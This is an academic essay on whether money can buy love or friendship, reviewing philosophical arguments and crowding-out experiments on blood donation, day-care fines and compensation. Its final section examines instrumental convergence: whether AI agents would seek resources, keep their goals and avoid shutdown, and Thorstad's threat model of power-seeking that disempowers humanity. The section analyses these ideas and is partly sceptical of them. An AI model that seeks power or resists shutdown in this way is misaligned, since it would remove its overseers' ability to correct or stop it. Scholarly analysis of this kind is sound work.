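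Brennan and Jaworski sometimes write "can" where they mean "may", as in "if you can give it away to someone, you can sell it to her". As a claim about what is possible, this is false. Vera gives the uncle her friendship, but she could not sell it to him, because visits she made only for a fee would be like Martin's. No auction rule or licence would make the sale possible. The example does not refute the claim that you may sell whatever you may give away, because a sale that cannot happen is not a wrongful one.

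Jon Elster, the theorist of by-products, made the same distinction in a 1992 book. He thought some bans on selling need a moral or practical justification, such as protecting people who would sell themselves into slavery out of desperation. But he considered a proposal to buy love, prizes, honours or divine grace "not so much objectionable as conceptually incoherent". Brennan and Jaworski could accept this distinction without giving up their thesis.

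The argument for the thesis challenges the earlier explanations more than the thesis itself does. The argument is that the meaning of payment is a convention. If payment spoils friendship only because people take money as an insult, people with different customs could buy friends.

### Cash gifts and hired mourners

Brennan's book excerpt *The Meaning of Money* collects evidence that payment means different things in different places. Among the Merina of Madagascar, a husband is expected to give his wife cash after sex, and she takes it as disrespectful if he does not. The Merina distinguish wives from prostitutes by whether the relationship is serious and loving, not by whether money changes hands. They also don't consider cash gifts thoughtless. Viviana Zelizer found that Americans didn't either between the 1870s and the 1930s, when families gave money at weddings and christenings as a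 sign of affection.

Hired mourners are another example. An American widow would probably be upset to learn that her son had paid strangers to attend his father's funeral. Brennan and Jaworski say that in Romania or China, or in the England of *Oliver Twist*, she might have thanked him for being a dutiful son.

Brennan and Jaworski apply the same reasoning to Sandel's example of a ghostwritten wedding speech. They imagine a Twin America where a good best man spends lavishly on a famous speechwriter and only a cheapskate writes his own speech, but the bride's parents must bake the cake themselves. A Twin Sandel has written a book deploring shop-bought wedding cakes. They conclude that "there's no deeper truth here", and they are probably right about wedding speeches.

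Jonker (2026), in *A Dilemma for Expressive Arguments Against Markets*, supports this view by separating two senses of "meaning". Smoke can mean fire because fire causes it, and nobody can change that by agreement. Smoke can also mean war if people use it as a signal, and they can agree on a different signal. Suppose a critic says that a market in bets on strangers' deaths means disrespect for life. If she means that such betting makes people callous, she needs evidence, and it may be possible to cure the callousness and keep the market. If she means that the market sends a callous message, people might be able to change the message, as activists did with the word "queer". Either way, she cannot show by reflection alone that the market must be abolished. Jonker does not conclude that all such objections fail, but he wants critics to defend the factual assumptions behind them.

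Jonker's distinction also limits what Brennan and Jaworski can conclude from the variety of customs. If the uncle found out about Martin's £50, he might feel insulted, though he might not if he had been brought up differently. But the fee would also be evidence of why Martin came, and different customs would not change Martin's reasons. Similarly, a Romanian widow who wants a proper funeral for her husband can get one by hiring mourners. But if she looks round the church to see how many people miss him, the hired mourners will mislead her, however respectable the custom.

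The Merina example is harder to interpret. Rondel (2021), in *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, points out that what the Merina understand as respectful sex may not be the same good that Westerners have in mind. If so, the example does not show that the good Westerners have in mind can survive being sold. It is also unclear what the husband's money buys. Many Western brides would be hurt not to receive a ring, but few people think a ring buys a bride's love.

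Brennan and Jaworski expect critics to say that such payments are not really market exchanges, because the husband means to show respect. They reply that we could then call the practice a "schmarket" and ask whether people may sell things there. That is a good answer about what people may sell, but it does not show whether cash can produce a wife's affection, since in this example the affection may well have existed already.

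### Lotteries without limits

Rondel makes a more general complaint by imagining a book called *Lotteries Without Limits*, which argues that people may distribute anything by random draw. If a reader objects that allocating sexual partners this way would be wrong or incoherent, the book's defenders reply that the meaning of lotteries is only a convention, which people should revise if the results would be good. They would be right that lotteries have no essential meaning, but we would learn very little about sexual partners from this.

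Rondel concludes that the critics' case depends on what goods mean, not on what markets mean. He thinks we should first ask what a Nobel Prize or a friendship is and how people ought to value it, and then whether selling it is compatible with valuing it that way. He adds that comparing the costs and benefits of a market assumes that the good stays the same when it is sold. It makes no sense to say that an auction would distribute Nobel Prizes more efficiently if the winning bidders would get something other than a Nobel Prize.

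Rondel is right about the comparison, but his appeal to meaning faces the same difficulty that Walzer faced, because the meaning of a good is also partly a convention. Rondel accepts that Westerners could think differently about friendship, but asks why they should. Brennan and Jaworski would answer that they should if it would do enough good. That is a reasonable answer about kidneys, because a patient needs the organ whatever people think it means. It works less well for friendship. If people began calling Martin a friend, they would be using the word differently, but the uncle would still lack what he had with Vera.

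### What a purchase reveals about the buyer

Sparks grants that people can hold almost any attitude towards the things they buy. But he thinks that in any culture, buying something expresses a preference for it over the alternatives. A man who regularly pays for intimacy, when he could have used the time and money to look for someone who wants him, shows that he prefers the paid kind. If unpaid intimacy is much more valuable, Sparks thinks the man's preference is open to criticism in any society.

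One objection is that someone who buys a hamburger when he could have spent the time with his family does not show that he prefers hamburgers to his family. Sparks replies that paid and freely given intimacy meet much the same need, so choosing between them is more like choosing between two hamburgers. Another objection is that nobody may be offering the man love. Sparks answers that the man could still try to improve his chances by putting time and effort into meeting people, and that if he never does, he shows that he prefers paid intimacy, plus the effort saved, to a chance of love.

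Brennan and Jaworski (2018), in *Come On, Come On, Love Me for the Money*, reply that people can buy such things without having defective preferences, and that Sparks has not shown that acting on a defective preference is wrong. They also say that he misunderstands their thesis, and that the ways people give love freely are not clearly better.

Their first reply is convincing. A ninety-year-old widower whose friends have all died may hire a companion and still value friendship above everything else he has lost. Sparks concedes that a particular buyer need not have the wrong attitude. He argues instead that a society can express the wrong attitude by permitting a market, and he thinks votes are the best example. Each sold vote removes some of the approval that elections are supposed to record. But this looks more like an objection to what vote-buying does to elections than to what it expresses.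 Sparks answers that someone who drops a bowling ball from a fourth-floor window shows a bad attitude to the pedestrians below even if he misses them. That is true, but only because bowling balls are dangerous, so he still has to show that the market is dangerous too.

Their last reply also has some merit. People often give their love to the good-looking or the well-connected, and many kind people never receive any. A market might distribute paid company more evenly. But people are still giving love, however unfairly, and the unfairness does not show that payment could distribute love too.

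The argument over which kind of love people should prefer makes sense only if there are two kinds. Brennan and Jaworski seem to have acted on this difference. They sold acknowledgements in their book to show that they were comfortable with markets, but they also thanked some of the buyers for free. Sparks takes this as an admission that bought and given acknowledgements are different goods, and it is hard to see why else anyone would want both.

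### Prices and attitudes

The philosopher Debra Satz takes a more moderate position, opposing some markets but mostly because they make people unequal. In *The Egalitarian Intuition*, her reply to Sandel in Boston Review, she argues that a price usually reveals little about how the buyer or seller values a thing. A believer can buy a Bible without thinking that the price measures its worth, and a paid carer can be attached to the children she looks after. Similarly, Jonker argues that a painter who sells a canvas he has worked on for years need not think the money replaces it, since he may just need the money more.

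Satz suspects that inequality explains much of the unease that Sandel attributes to corruption. She mentions a chain of kidney transplants that linked sixty people, in which patients' relatives and friends bartered organs on their behalf. People who dislike kidney markets seem to accept such chains, even though the donors give kidneys to get kidneys. Satz thinks they accept the chains because the rich cannot use money to get ahead.

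Her argument is a strong case against the idea that merely putting a price on something spoils it. But she makes an exception at the start for "those few cases, such as friendship, where the good itself is destroyed through sale". This exception fits the rest of her argument. The carer can love the children and take her wages because she is paid for her work, not for loving them.

### A position that almost nobody holds

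In *Markets with Limits* (2022), Taylor argues that the whole debate is misdirected. He says Brennan and Jaworski attack a view that almost no critic of markets holds, namely that people may give certain goods away but must never sell them. He also thinks that probably nobody believes a sale can be wrong solely because of what it communicates. He had already argued, in *Satz and Semiotics* (2020), that Brennan and Jaworski were wrong to attribute such an argument to Satz.

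Rondel's reading of the critics partly supports Taylor. He distinguishes a single sale from a system of laws and institutions for trading something, and says that critics usually object to the system. Elizabeth Anderson, for example, argues against a market in surrogate pregnancy. Rondel doubts that she would object to a handful of paid surrogacies if they were needed to prevent some great evil. If he is right, examples of harmless individual sales do little to refute her.

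Still, "nobody" is too strong. Sandel wrote that a market in children would "express" the wrong way of valuing them, and Jonker reads him as objecting to what the market expresses, apart from any harm it does. Sparks and Rondel both openly defend objections of this kind, though they were responding to Brennan and Jaworski, whose attack may have prompted some people to take up the position.

Taylor blames academic incentives. According to the Independent Institute's review, he argues that professors are supposed to offer their arguments freely in a common search for truth, but universities now pay them for articles and citations regardless of the ideas' merit. So in Taylor's view, payment has damaged scholarly debate itself.

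His book also distinguishes the ontological limits of markets (what nobody could sell) from the moral limits (what nobody should sell). This distinction removes much of the disagreement. Brennan and Jaworski can say that there is nothing wrong with trying to buy a friend, while Sandel can say that it will not work.

### Paying for the introduction

It is more plausible that money can buy love and friendship indirectly. The Cato Institute review of Sandel's book, which pointed out that money helps with introductions, also argues that it is a mistake to look only at single payments. Nobody can buy love with a one-off transfer, but the review argues that people can buy "at least its maintenance" through a long-term package deal, in which each gives love and gets love back. It adds that no lover or friend would keep giving without getting something at least as good in return.

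This last claim is too strong. People nurse husbands and wives with advanced dementia for years and get very little back. Even when love is mutual, each person may love the other without requiring love in return, which is how Sparks distinguishes exchanging gifts from trading. And if two people did trade love for love, neither would be buying it with money.

The reviewer's argument is stronger for introductions, and many purchases can help. Money pays for a dating agency, a train fare, or a hearing aid that lets a deaf man follow the conversation at dinner. It can pay for a cleaner, which gives a tired couple a free evening, and for a babysitter so that they can go out. Payments between the couple can also help. Brennan and Jaworski describe two computer scientists, Bethany Soule and Daniel Reeves, who pay each other for household tasks. One of them can be pleased to have earned $40 instead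 of resenting having done the dishes last time. Buying and selling chores may make their marriage happier.

All of these are enabling means, which raise the chance of a good without producing it. The agency introduces two people, but whether either comes to love the other depends on what they find when they meet.

The earlier explanations all allow this kind of spending, because each restricts only what produces the good. A chemist can pay for a year away from teaching, a suitor for his train fare and a swimmer for lessons, but somebody still has to do the judging, loving or swimming.

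The same payment can be an enabling means with one person and an excluded means with another. Jonker discusses a rich man's daughter who pays people to attend his funeral. Normally we would infer that the guests did not care enough to come without the money. But if the funeral is somewhere remote and the money covers their travel, it may only have removed an obstacle for people who were already grieving. Suppose she sends £800 to each of two old colleagues. The first payment helps to bring a mourner who wanted to come but could not afford the flight, while the second brings someone who was hoping for a free holiday.

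Spending can therefore attract counterfeits along with the good. A wealthy man who gives generous parties will meet more people who might become his friends, but also more people who come only for the parties. He may find it harder to tell them apart than a poor man would. Jonker is fairly optimistic about such problems. He suggests that if paid mourning became common, people would find new ways to show that their grief was sincere, such as an independent host who could prove that nobody had paid the guests. Similarly, the wealthy man could join a choir where nobody knows what he earns.

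### Custom and the odds

Custom settles some of these questions, such as whether a cash gift is rude and whether a best man should write his own speech. It also affects which goods people want in the first place. In a society whose members did not care why their companions visited, as long as the soup was hot and the cribbage was good, money would buy people all the company they wanted. But that would be because they had stopped wanting what Vera gives the uncle, not because they had found a way to buy it.

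Brennan and Jaworski could reply that such people might be no worse off, and the explanations of why payment fails don't prove them wrong. Those explanations cover what a person who wants a friend has to have, but they don't settle whether she should want one, and customs may reasonably differ on that.

The disagreement about indirect purchase is partly about wording. Suppose a man pays for therapy, a dating agency and a shorter working week, and after three years he is happily married. The Cato reviewer and Sandel would agree about everything that happened but could describe it differently. The reviewer might say that he bought love in instalments, while Sandel could say that he bought therapy, introductions and free time, and that his wife then fell in love with him.

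They could still disagree about how much his chances would have improved with more money, which is a question of fact. The answer probably depends on what obstacles a person faces. A bus pass or a hearing aid may transform a lonely pensioner's life, but more money is unlikely to do much for a lonely billionaire.

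## Whether payment drives out the motive that made the good valuable

Since the early 1970s, researchers have run experiments on whether payment changes people's motives. Economists use the term *motivational crowding out* for the hypothesis that offering someone money for something she would have done out of generosity, duty or interest can weaken that motive. If the motive weakens enough, she will do less than if nobody had offered her anything.

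Frey and Jegen, who surveyed the early evidence, trace the idea to two separate branches of social science. One began with Richard Titmuss, a British social policy researcher, who argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood and make it less safe. The other began in psychology, where in 1971 Edward Deci paid students to solve puzzles, stopped paying them, and then left them alone with the puzzles and some magazines. They tended to spend less time on the puzzles than students he had never paid.

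### Blood as blood and blood as a gift

Titmuss also claimed that a market in blood takes away people's freedom to give it. This puzzled the economist Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out in 1972 that a market seems only to add an option, since anyone who wants to give blood for nothing still can.

David Dick uses his theory of transformable goods to interpret Titmuss's work on blood donation. A patient who needs a transfusion wants safe blood of the right type, and selling the blood changes neither property. But blood that is sold is no longer a gift, so a donor who wants to give to a stranger can't do so by selling it. The same sale can therefore give the patient what he wants while defeating the donor's purpose.

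This doesn't fully answer Arrow, because the donor could turn down the money. Lis-Clarke distinguishes two forms of crowding out. Payment may change how the person who receives it sees the good, or it may change how other people see it. In the second form, if clinics pay £50 a pint, a woman who gives hers for nothing may feel that she has merely saved the clinic £50. To answer Arrow, Titmuss needs something like this second form, and whether donors react that way is an empirical question.

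### Paying Swedish blood donors

In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson invited 262 students in Gothenburg to take the health examination that Sweden requires of new blood donors. They randomly divided the students into three groups. The first group was offered no money. The second was offered 50 kronor, about $7, for taking the examination. The third could keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

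| Share who agreed | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | 29% | 37% | 33% |

The fall from 52% to 30% among the women was statistically significant, unlike the fall from 43% to 33% among all the students. If payment made no difference to women, a gap that large would turn up in only about one such experiment in forty. But Mellström and Johannesson say their sample was too small to compare women with men. They also had not planned that comparison, and researchers who look at subgroups afterwards have more chances to find a fluke.

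The study also measured willingness to take an examination, not donations. This matters less than it might seem, because 78% of the people found suitable in those sessions, most of whom came from the study, gave blood within a year.

The effect of the charity option is hard to explain if money simply weakened the women's wish to help, since anyone who received 50 kronor could have given it to charity on the way home. Mellström and Johannesson prefer an explanation by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who suggest that people do good partly to be seen as good, and that a payment makes their generosity harder to see. On that explanation, the women who refused were as generous as the others but had lost a way of showing it, much as Brennan and Pettit's account of esteem would predict.

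This explanation is only moderately convincing because the students sat apart and answered on paper, so few people would have known who refused, although those who agreed did travel to the hospital together by bus. Bénabou and Tirole allow that people also want to look good to themselves, which could explain a private choice, but that wish is hard to distinguish from wanting to be generous.

### Rewards at real blood drives

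Larger trials with real donors suggest the opposite. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013) reviewed the field evidence in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations*, published in *Science*. They argue that the World Health Organization, which had opposed paying donors for nearly 40 years, relied on surveys, laboratory studies and uncontrolled comparisons. In a post on a World Bank blog, Macis reports that 18 of the 19 kinds of reward studied increased donations. The rewards were offered in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina, and ranged from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work. The exception was a free cholesterol test, which people in earlier surveys had named as one of the rewards they would like most.

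More valuable rewards had larger effects. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, reports that in the Argentine trial the more valuable economic rewards brought in more blood, but smaller rewards, information and social recognition did not. The studies that checked safety found no sign that rewards attracted donors with less usable blood.

These results refute the broad claim that any reward reduces the supply of blood, but they are weaker evidence about selling blood. Macis notes that the organisers did not describe the rewards as payment, and usually gave them to everyone who came, including people who were found unable to donate. A donor who gets a T-shirt can easily think of it as a thank-you, so she may still have given a gift. Mellström and Johannesson's students, by contrast, read that they would receive "compensation". Macis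 also points out that people in the field trials did not know they were being studied, so they may have worried less about what others thought of them.

Payment can produce a large supply of something similar to donated blood. Companies in the United States pay people for plasma, the liquid part of blood, and the country collects more than half of the world's supply. Titmuss could reply, probably correctly, that few of those people are making a gift, but a patient who needs a plasma product has no reason to mind.

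Supply can also rise while some people's motives weaken. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2011), in *Rewarding Altruism?*, ran an experiment with nearly 100,000 Americans in which offers of gift cards increased donations. But people who received a reward they hadn't heard about beforehand were less likely to donate later than people who had received nothing. This may be the kind of crowding out Titmuss had in mind, although the study's overall result went against him. Or they may have learned to wait for the next gift card.

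### Late parents in Haifa

The most famous experiment on the subject used a penalty instead of a reward. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

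The six centres averaged 8 late pickups each per week before the fine and 16 while it was in force. After the researchers cancelled it without giving a reason, the average over the next four weeks was nearly 19. The four centres that never had a fine went from 10 late pickups a week to about 8.

Many people who cite the study take it to show that the fine replaced guilt with a price, and Gneezy and Rustichini also offer this explanation. Parents may first have seen the teacher as doing them a kindness, which they should not abuse, and later as selling extra hours, which they could buy as they liked. On this account, lateness stayed high after the fine ended because, as they put it, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." The money from the fines went to the owners, not the teachers.

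But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which nobody's conscience changes. The contract did not say what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. They would still have known this after the fine ended, so this explanation fits the last four weeks rather better than the first. Gneezy and Rustichini say that they cannot tell from their data which of the two is right.

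A French city that later fined late parents at its municipal nurseries did not get the Haifa result. It had brought parents into a working group beforehand, and it stressed the trouble lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. So parents had less reason to see the fine as a price, and less reason to think it was the worst that could happen. The comparison therefore doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it suggests that the design of the Haifa fine mattered a good deal.

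### Compensation for nuclear waste and power lines

The same difficulty affects a well-known Swiss survey. In the 1990s the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, first without compensation and then with it. *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post on their 1997 paper, reports that among 305 residents, the share willing to accept the site fell from 50.8% to 24.6% when compensation was offered. In another survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the offer made no difference.

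Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained this with a simple model. A resident chooses how strongly to support the site, *s*, so as to maximise

*u(s) = p(s)(b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s)*

Here *p(s)* is the chance that the site goes ahead, which rises with support. If it does, the resident gets a benefit *b*, suffers a harm *e* and receives a payment *r*. Supporting the site takes effort, *c(s)*, but also brings the satisfaction of doing one's duty, *m(s, r)*. A larger payment makes the site more attractive, which should increase support. But if people feel less dutiful when they are paid, it also reduces the satisfaction they get from supporting the site. Support falls when this second effect outweighs the first.

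The model also allows for another way the offer could have reduced support. A resident who hears that the government will pay him thousands of dollars a year may conclude that the site is more dangerous than he thought. His estimate of *e* rises, and his support falls even though his sense of duty hasn't changed.

In *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018) tested a similar case on a much larger scale. They asked roughly 6,600 German households how they would vote on new power lines in their neighbourhood, and randomly chose which ones to offer compensation. With no offer, 66.8% said they would vote in favour. When the household would get €100, €250 or €500 a year, 62.6% did. When the money would go to the community, to be spent on nature conservation, 65.5% did, a drop that could easily be chance.

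A fall of four percentage points is far smaller than the Swiss one, and it was no longer significant once the researchers left out people in cities, who were the least likely to get a power line. When asked for their reasons, about 37% of the opponents who had been offered compensation said they had taken it as a bad sign, and only 10% said it was too low. This supports the idea that the offer changed at least some opponents' beliefs about the harm. A more recent choice experiment, by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, found the opposite of the Swiss result: economic incentives could help reduce opposition to a nearby nuclear waste site.

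Changed beliefs probably don't explain every case. According to Schnedler and Vanberg (2014), a review by Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes found that such explanations fit only about a third of the economic experiments it covered. In much of the rest, the offer of money seemed to change what kind of situation people thought they were in. Even very small sums can have this effect. Gneezy and Rustichini describe an experiment in which students were paid 60 shekels each to take part and answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Those offered a further tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who were not offered extra money. The students probably learned nothing about the questions from so small an offer, but they may well have found it insulting.

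### Pay and interest in the work

Most paid work involves larger sums, and there the evidence is more favourable to payment. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined four decades of research from schools, workplaces and sport, covering 212,468 people. People who were interested in a task for its own sake did it better, whether or not they also had an incentive. Interest better predicted the quality of their work, and incentives better predicted the quantity. The paper concludes that interest and incentives are not necessarily opposed.

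One of their findings partly supports crowding out. Interest mattered less to performance when the reward depended directly on results, as with a commission on each sale, than when the connection was looser, as with a salary. The main result is also weaker evidence against crowding out than it first appears, because it shows that interested people perform well even when they are paid, but not whether the pay made them less interested. To find that out, researchers have to measure what people do when the money stops, as Deci did. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 similar experiments and found that people who had expected a tangible reward for a task tended to choose it less often afterwards.

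The two findings are compatible because an employer usually keeps paying, which can hide a change in motive. Strong incentives tend to raise output, so earlier researchers could not tell whether workers' other reasons for trying hard had weakened. *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding Out of Nonmonetary Motives*, a field experiment, compared the same paid workers under different conditions and found that those reasons did weaken, although a minority of workers reported that incentives made them more motivated. An employer who only measures output would have no reason to notice this change, but someone who wants her colleagues to care about the work might.

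### Apologies with and without a coupon

Adding money can make an apology more effective, even though we want the other person to be sorry, not to pay us off. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on 1.5 million customers of the taxi app Uber whose rides had been late. Customers who received an apology with a coupon for a future trip used Uber more afterwards than those who received only an apology or nothing. In some cases an apology alone was worse than sending nothing, particularly when the company had to apologise repeatedly.

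The money did not spoil these apologies, and it may have made them more believable, because a coupon costs the company more than an email does. But riders' later spending mainly shows whether they were willing to use Uber again. Most people whose taxi is late probably want compensation and a more punctual taxi next time, and few wonder whether the company feels remorse. A woman whose brother missed her wedding wants him to be sorry. If he sent her a coupon, she might forgive him sooner or never speak to him again, and the riders' spending doesn't show which is more likely.

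### What an experiment could tell the uncle's family

The experiments are most useful for goods that only sometimes survive payment. A hospital could learn from a good trial whether bonuses make nurses who care about their patients rarer. A blood service could learn whether cash, vouchers or a letter of thanks brings in the most donors, and whether those donors come back. The answers will probably differ from place to place, since people's reactions to money depend partly on custom.

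Friendship is harder to study in this way. Suppose researchers found paid visitors for 500 lonely people and unpaid volunteers for another 500. After a year they stopped the payments, and over the following year 20% of the paid visitors and 45% of the volunteers kept coming. This would help the lonely uncle's family judge their chances of finding him a friend by paying someone like Martin. But to count the visitors who kept coming as friends, the researchers would have to assume that people who visit without pay are friends. Their data wouldn't test that assumption, because the same people would have kept visiting even if it were false. A stranger conditioned to do favours, as in Hurley's example, would keep visiting too.

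Crowding out does not explain what was wrong with Martin's visits. He had no wish to see the uncle before the family offered him £50, so there was no friendly motive for the money to drive out.

In the experiments, when a small reward puts people off, a larger one often brings them back, which is why Gneezy and Rustichini called their paper on the IQ test *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*. A larger fee couldn't have helped the uncle in the same way, because even a trust that paid Martin for life would only have made Martin's visits more dependable.

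Vera is the one for whom the evidence could matter, because she already visits for the uncle's sake, a motive that payment might weaken. Nobody has tested this on people like her, and the results from blood donors and day-care centres are too mixed to predict what £50 a visit would do. If the family want to help her, paying her bus fare would probably be safer.

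## Whether an AI with such a goal would still seek resources

Paying Vera's bus fare would help a friendship with her without buying it, and an AI that wanted a friend might want money for similar purposes. How much it would want, and what it would do to get it, depends on how well the argument for instrumental convergence applies to such goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its standard formulation in 2012. He claimed that survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would make an agent more likely to achieve what it wants, and that this holds in many different situations and for "a wide range of final goals". He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Even an agent that cares only about calculating the digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers.

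Bostrom's thesis covers "a wide range" of goals, but not necessarily all of them. If money were useless to an agent that wanted someone to love it freely, Bostrom could treat that goal as an exception and keep his thesis. So neither the thesis alone nor the fact that love is not for sale settles whether such an agent would seek resources.

### Goals drawn at random

Nobody can check every possible goal, so several philosophers have asked what an agent with a random goal would do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses this method to defend part of Bostrom's thesis. He imagines an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events towards one of several final outcomes. Each outcome has a random *utility*, a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent always takes the branch with the highest *expected utility*, the average of the utilities it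 might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. Assigning utilities at random favours no outcome in advance and allows any pattern of preferences, but it almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

Tarsney treats power as the range of results an agent could bring about. If one branch offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random preferences is more likely to take it, because the extra options can't make the agent worse off and will sometimes include the one it likes best. If a branch widens the agent's options so that it could make any outcome it liked slightly more probable, the agent is practically certain to take that branch.

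Money, energy and computing power may widen an agent's options in this way, since they help with whatever it decides to do, but Tarsney admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". A larger grant brings Sally closer to her Nobel Prize only if she can use it to do better chemistry, which she can't if she has run out of ideas. The argument for survival needs less idealization. An agent that stays alive can do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it had died, but it also has other options.

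Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney's results often don't settle which option an agent would prefer in such cases. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one would prefer the first position, where it can be certain of a good outcome, to the second, where its chance would be 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome would prefer the second position, because it would have a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. We can't say which position an agent would choose unless we know something about its goals.

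Someone who wants one particular woman to love him is hard to please in this sense. Even protection against many disasters does little for him unless it makes her more likely to love him.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about agents that could get near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. This is harder to apply to an agent that wants a certain woman to love it freely. If the agent could decide whether she loved it, like Sartre's lover with a potion, her love would not be free. Such an agent would have less reason than most to want power over her, though it might still want a great deal of power over the trains, the electricity supply and its own maintenance.

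In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow had already used random goals to reach a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either, whatever the acts are. When there are more acts, or a series of choices, he finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that lead to more choices later. In many cases she is also more likely to keep her present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or resources.

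One of his examples shows why these are biases and not guarantees. Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or she can adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. The three possible results are *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new desires. If their values are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so Sia prefers to keep her desires two times in three and to change them one time in three.

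A bias towards having more choices is also different from a bias towards staying alive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most possible plans involve playing at least once, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

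Tarsney and Gallow differ partly because they describe outcomes differently. For Tarsney, an agent that dies and an agent that lives but does nothing can reach the same outcome. Gallow thinks a real agent might care which of these it did, just as an agent calculating pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to seize more computers. If the act is part of the outcome, no branch allows every outcome that another allows, so Tarsney's simplest argument for survival no longer applies. Sally is the kind of agent Gallow has in mind, because she cares how she got her prize as well as whether she has it.

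### What an agent would do to get them

An agent may find resources useful and still not think them worth pursuing. Gallow says a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire. He would rather have the time, and he would probably fail. He also imagines that Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. If she stopped to develop advanced technology first, you would only wait longer.

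Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources at far lower cost than we can. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the costs are low is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is only partly convincing, because costs also depend on an agent's abilities. An agent's desires determine how much it minds spending a day on something, but not whether it can earn a million pounds in that day. Bostrom's argument relies on such abilities. He expects mature technology to make resources so easy to acquire that even a small benefit could justify getting more.

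Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would be useful for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The third and strongest is that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. The usual argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that few people seek control over all of humanity, and that most would find it unappealing.

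Thorstad's examples are people, who usually have scruples that an AI system might lack. He replies that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing understand morality well. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a system can know what is fair without caring about it, and an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do when acting on its own. His reply is therefore not reassuring, though the distinction between the three claims is still useful.

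*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic question of what it means for resources to "promote" a goal. The obvious account is that they raise the probability of achieving it. The paper argues that neither this account nor one based on "fit" can support a dangerous form of convergence. An agent might still want some money simply because it raises the probability of achieving its goal.

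### Goals about the agent's own actions

The best-known attempt to prove convergence mathematically is a 2021 paper led by the AI researcher Alexander Turner. As Thorstad explains, the paper starts with an agent that gets a reward for each state it visits, then swaps the rewards among the states. Under most of these rearrangements, the agent does best by keeping its options open. That usually means avoiding shutdown, because an agent that has shut down stays in one state forever.

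In separate work, Turner found that the strength of this tendency depends on what the agent's goal is about. The tendency is strong for goals about what the agent observes over time, moderate for goals about states of the world, and absent for goals about complete sequences of actions and observations.

A small example shows why. An agent first chooses "live" or "die", and then presses a button twice, choosing left or right each time. If it chose to live, a screen shows L or R after each press. If it chose to die, the buttons do nothing and the screen stays dark.

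Suppose the agent cares about everything it sees on the screen, and each possible sequence of screens has an independent random value. Living can lead to four sequences (LL, LR, RL and RR), but dying leads to only one. Each of the five is equally likely to have the highest value, so living is best with probability 4/5. If the agent cares only about the final screen, living can lead to two results and dying to one, so living is best with probability 2/3.

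If the agent also cares which buttons it presses, pressing left twice in front of a dark screen differs from pressing right twice. Living and dying then each lead to four sequences, so living is best with probability 1/2. More presses make the contrast sharper.

| What the agent cares about | Chance that living is best, two presses | Ten presses |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it observes | 4/5 | 1,024/1,025 |
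| The final state only | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Everything it does and observes | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The probability of 1/2 depends on an odd idea of death, in which the "dead" agent still exists and goes on pressing buttons but has lost control of its surroundings. If it stopped acting altogether, dying would lead to a single sequence and the probability would return to 4/5.

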